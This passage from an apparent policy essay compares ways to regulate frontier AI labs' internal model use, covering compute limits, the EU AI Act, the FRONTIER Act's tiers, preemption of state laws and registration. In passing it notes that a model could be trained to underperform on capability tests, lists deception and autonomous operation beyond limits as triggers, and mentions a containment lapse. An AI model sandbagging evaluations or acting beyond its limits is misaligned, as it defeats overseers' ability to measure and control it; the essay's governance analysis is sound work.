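Their alternative is a limit on the total computing power a company uses to run the model. Suppose legislators set the limit at 10^24 operations. A model with 300 billion active parameters uses about 6×10^11 operations per token, so it would reach the limit after about 1.7 trillion tokens. If 500 engineers each had agents that processed 20 million tokens a day, they would use 10 billion tokens a day and reach the limit after about 167 days, near the end of the example laboratory's six months. With ten times as many agents, they would reach it in 17 days. Officials could check a company's total against computing records, but a small team could do dangerous work while staying well below the limit.

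The EU could address internal use explicitly with a very short amendment. Article 2(1)(a) already applies to providers who put AI systems into service. If it also applied to providers who put general-purpose models into service, the Act would clearly cover the example laboratory's model once engineers in Paris used it, and the argument for coverage would no longer rest on a recital. The amendment would change nothing if only the San Francisco staff had access to the model.

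### Starting the duties earlier

If a law's duties start with training, the law does not have to define when use begins. President Biden's reporting order started them there. Officials would then hear about a model months before anyone could rely on it.

The FRONTIER Act adopts this approach only in part. A company becomes a frontier developer when it has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, but the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A laboratory halfway through its first large run could therefore argue that it has no frontier model yet. California's law avoids this uncertainty by including companies that intend to use that much computing power.

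Starting at training also has a drawback, because officials receive a plan for a model whose abilities nobody knows yet. Some runs fail, and others produce nothing dangerous. Drug regulation starts at a later stage, but still well before sale. In the United States, a company must file an application with the Food and Drug Administration before it gives anyone an unapproved drug, and may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. It can do test-tube and animal studies before filing. A company that gave an experimental drug only to its own employees would still need to apply.

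The closest equivalent for AI would be a duty that began when a model first gained access to people or systems outside a closed test. The example laboratory would have reached that point when its coding agent could first change software that a live service depended on. A hacking evaluation with an open internet connection would also trigger the duty. This trigger fits the danger better than the start of training does, but it may be harder to pinpoint than the first dose in a drug trial, because a model may gain its permissions one at a time.

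Legislators could also base the duties on what a model can do. This would cover a small distilled model with dangerous abilities, which every compute threshold in the state laws misses. Kwon and Casper mention sophisticated deception, autonomous operation beyond set limits, and advanced abilities in biology or chemistry as possible triggers.

But someone has to measure those abilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for relying on measurements that do not exist. It finds no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement, loss of control or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Under the framework, the government's testing centre would develop methods later, together with the companies whose models it would measure. A company could also train a model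 to do badly on the tests, or not look for an ability that would bring new duties.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

The designs discussed so far require officials to decide whether each model is covered. A law could instead apply to everything a company does with advanced AI once the company is large enough. Renaming a model, improving only its scaffold or releasing a distilled student would then not change whether the law applies. The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 came close to this approach.

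The FRONTIER Act would require outside assessment mainly for the largest companies. A "very large" developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge its risk management as a whole. The U.S. House of Representatives text expressly includes risks from internal use. The assessor would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that new capabilities had undermined an earlier favourable finding. This partly solves the problem of systems changing between fixed reviews. The assessor would also judge whether the company's safety measures were good enough, whereas the auditor under Illinois's law checks only whether the company followed them.

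Everything then depends on how the law defines a large company. The bill looks at the previous 36 months and uses two tests together:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Incident reports; transparency report on release |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Framework, internal-use summaries, registration, yearly audit |
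| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

Adding a spending test to such a low revenue limit would cover some heavily funded laboratories that the states treat as small. One that earned $100 million over three years and spent $5 billion would count as large. A laboratory with no sales would still count as small, because a large one must meet both tests. The example laboratory would be large only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development. At the chip prices used earlier, its 2×10^26 operations cost about $280 million, so it would need to have spent another $720 million on research, failed runs, security and evaluation, which is plausible for a frontier laboratory but not certain.

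The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. It also directs the department to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when it sets them. Those advances make dangerous models possible with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the department could not do so.

Good assessors may also be hard to find. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet, so the government should do it at first and always keep the power to step in. The bill would postpone the assessments until a year after the department licenses an organisation with the capacity to do them, so the assessments would never begin if no organisation qualified.

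Other proposals would place a general duty of care on developers, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 includes such a duty (Roll Call, *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, 2026). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated another. According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe. The senators had not published the text by mid-September. As reported, the blocking power would not affect a model that its maker never released, and an internal coding agent might not count as a "product" under the design requirement.

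### Narrowing the research exemptions

None of the federal bills discussed here exempts companies' research, so the design of such an exemption matters mainly for the EU. The EU AI Act could exempt work according to its purpose, its scale or how well researchers contain it. Purpose is the hardest to check, and a limit on scale would deny the exemption to large scientific projects. Containment is the most useful of the three criteria, and Pistillo's comparison with the EU's chemicals rules also suggests it.

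The EU could, for example, limit its development exemptions to periods when a model remained in a closed environment and the company did not rely on its output for other work. A model organism built for safety research would still qualify. The example laboratory's coding agent would lose the exemption once engineers started using its code, whatever the company called the project. An inspector could check network connections and permissions much more easily than a researcher's motives.

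The main objection to a strict rule is that containment can fail by accident. OpenAI, for example, meant to keep the models in its July test off the internet. Under such a rule, a laboratory would lose its exemption as soon as its safeguards failed, and might then breach duties it had no reason to prepare for. A sensible rule would base the exemption on whether the laboratory had taken adequate precautions, and require a report if they failed.

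US export rules instead test whether research is open. They do not control technology or software that arises from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish. Research is fundamental if researchers ordinarily publish and share such results and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A university group that plans to publish can therefore work with foreign colleagues without a licence for its results. A company running identical experiments cannot claim the exclusion if it keeps its findings secret.

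This openness test is easier to apply than the EU's "sole purpose" condition, and it creates the opposite incentive. A laboratory would lose its exemption by keeping a research model secret, whereas under the EU Act it may lose the exemption by publishing one. The law would then cover most of a frontier laboratory's internal work. An openness test makes sense in export control because there is little point in restricting knowledge that everyone will soon have, but publishing the weights of a model that can help make a pathogen increases the danger. An AI law could instead reward researchers for publishing their methods and findings without requiring them to release weights.

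### Registration

Registration costs a company much less than an audit and lets officials know whom to ask. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, and the penalty would be $10,000 a day. The Commerce Department would publish the list of companies. New York has a similar registration duty, but it applies only if some of the work takes place in the state.

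The statement would list the company's name, offices, main owners and contacts, but not its models. New York's office can ask for more information in a statement, while the federal bill has no equivalent clause. Legislators could require the statement to include one line for each frontier model, giving its training compute, the date training finished and whether staff were using it. For the example laboratory, that line would be the first regular notice to any government that the model existed.

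A list of unreleased models would be sensitive. Kwon and Casper warn that internal models are valuable targets for theft, partly because competition pushes companies to deploy them before they have strong security. Registration also depends on companies honestly reporting what they have. The 2025 bill by Hawley and Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to outline proposals for automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. Such monitoring could reveal a very large undeclared training run, but it would be much more intrusive than a registration form.

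### What would happen to the state laws

A wider federal law could still reduce coverage if it preempted the state laws, so that states could no longer enforce them. The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* explains that the bill's sponsors also want one national standard instead of differing state laws. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it.

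The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that this preemption would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considered the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

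The sponsors partly took that advice. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act limits preemption to three functions: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. But those functions make up most of what the state frontier laws do, and the new clause has no expiry date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the preemption. The Act's text blocks only "new substantive obligations", however, so a state could argue that its existing law survives. General laws would remain in force, which should protect California's unfair competition case against OpenAI. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they fall outside the three functions.

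Preemption could reduce regulation of the example laboratory's internal use. Suppose the laboratory had spent $900 million on AI development in three years. With annual revenue of $600 million, it is a large developer under state law, but it would not meet the federal spending test. It would have no federal duty to publish a framework or send summaries of internal risks, and California could no longer require it to do either.

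The bill would give a large developer a year to publish its framework, but the preemption clause has no delayed start. If the clause blocks existing state laws at all, it would do so as soon as the president signed the bill. California's framework duty could therefore stop applying up to a year before the federal one began. Legislators could easily avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties applied.

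The preemption clause is also broader than the federal duties in one respect, because it covers state rules on reporting incidents "involving an AI model", not just frontier models. A state might therefore be unable to require an incident report from the maker of a powerful distilled model, even though the federal law would not require one either. A court could narrow the clause by relying on its heading, which refers to frontier AI.

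### Costs of a wider scope

Universities and small laboratories would face very different costs under the two main bills. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill exempts neither group, and its minimum fine of $1 million a day would be ruinous for most of them. They are protected mainly because few can afford 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act's spending test protects them better. A university with billions of dollars in tuition and hospital income would not count as a large developer unless it had also spent $1 billion on AI. A small company that trained a frontier model would still have to report incidents, but this would cost little if it had none.

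Disclosure is a more serious concern for commercial laboratories. The FRONTIER Act lets them remove trade secrets from published documents if they send Commerce an unredacted copy. It also exempts the licensed assessors' reports from freedom-of-information requests. It has no such exemption for the quarterly summaries of internal use, although companies submit them confidentially and the department must limit access to them. The general exemption for confidential business information would probably protect most of their contents, so this looks like a drafting gap. Under any of these bills, secrecy would also leave the public knowing little about internal models.

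Vague terms add to the burden because companies cannot tell in advance what the law requires. In the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system acts against its instructions. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes three paragraphs when the user asked for two. The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control". It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", but this hardly narrows the term because a risk can be present for years before it causes harm. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents that companies must report.

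A wider law could also encourage companies to move work abroad or describe it differently, especially when the change is cheap. The example laboratory could avoid most EU duties by blocking the Paris office's accounts, and a stricter EU rule would give it more reason to do so. Europe would then lose some of the research, and the model would be no safer. Moving a whole American laboratory would cost far more and would achieve little under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill covers any entity operating in US interstate or foreign commerce. A company that sold its products in the United States would remain covered wherever it trained its models, and emergency orders would also bind its affiliates.

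Relabelling is harder to prevent. A laboratory could call six months of engineering work an extended evaluation, or treat each new permission for the model as too minor to review. A functional definition of internal use would help, because it would cover any work whose results the company relies on, whatever the company calls it. Kwon and Casper add that penalties work only if officials can discover violations, which makes whistleblower protection essential. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection, so employees would still depend on state law and other federal rules.

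### Which design would help with the example laboratory

| Design | Effect on the six months of internal use | What officials would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Name internal use | Risk review before staff rely on the model; regular summaries to a federal agency | The share of the successor's code that the model writes |
| Start at training | Notice months before the model is ready | Information about its use |
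| Start at a capability | Duties once tests show it can automate research | An agreed test |
| Regulate the company | Covers scaffolds and distilled models too | Outside assessment, if only the largest companies need it |
| Narrow research exemptions | Clearer coverage if staff in Paris use the model | Any power over use in San Francisco alone |
| Register companies | A contact to question | The model's existence, unless the form asks for it |

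Naming internal use in federal law would change the result most. No federal rule requires the example laboratory to assess or report on the model, and the EU's rules probably stop applying if the company blocks access from Paris. Under a law like the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to review the risks before its engineers relied on the model, and Commerce could stop that use in an emergency. Both provisions would apply in every state, but the company would have to review risks only if it met the spending test, while the emergency power would cover frontier developers of any size. California already requires summaries of internal risks, so the federal law would improve on California's mainly through stricter review, broader incident reports and emergency powers.

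Even this bill would miss the unusual part of the laboratory's work, which is using one model to help build the next. An emergency order would extend to later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, but a successor that used the model's code and not its outputs as training data could fall outside the order unless the secretary named it. Legislators could address this by requiring developers to report whenever they use one frontier model for a substantial part of the work on another. They would have to define "substantial", perhaps by the share of code or experiments the model produces, and companies would complain that those shares are hard to measure. But a laboratory whose chief executive can estimate publicly that AI writes 90% of its code could give a regulator a similar estimate.
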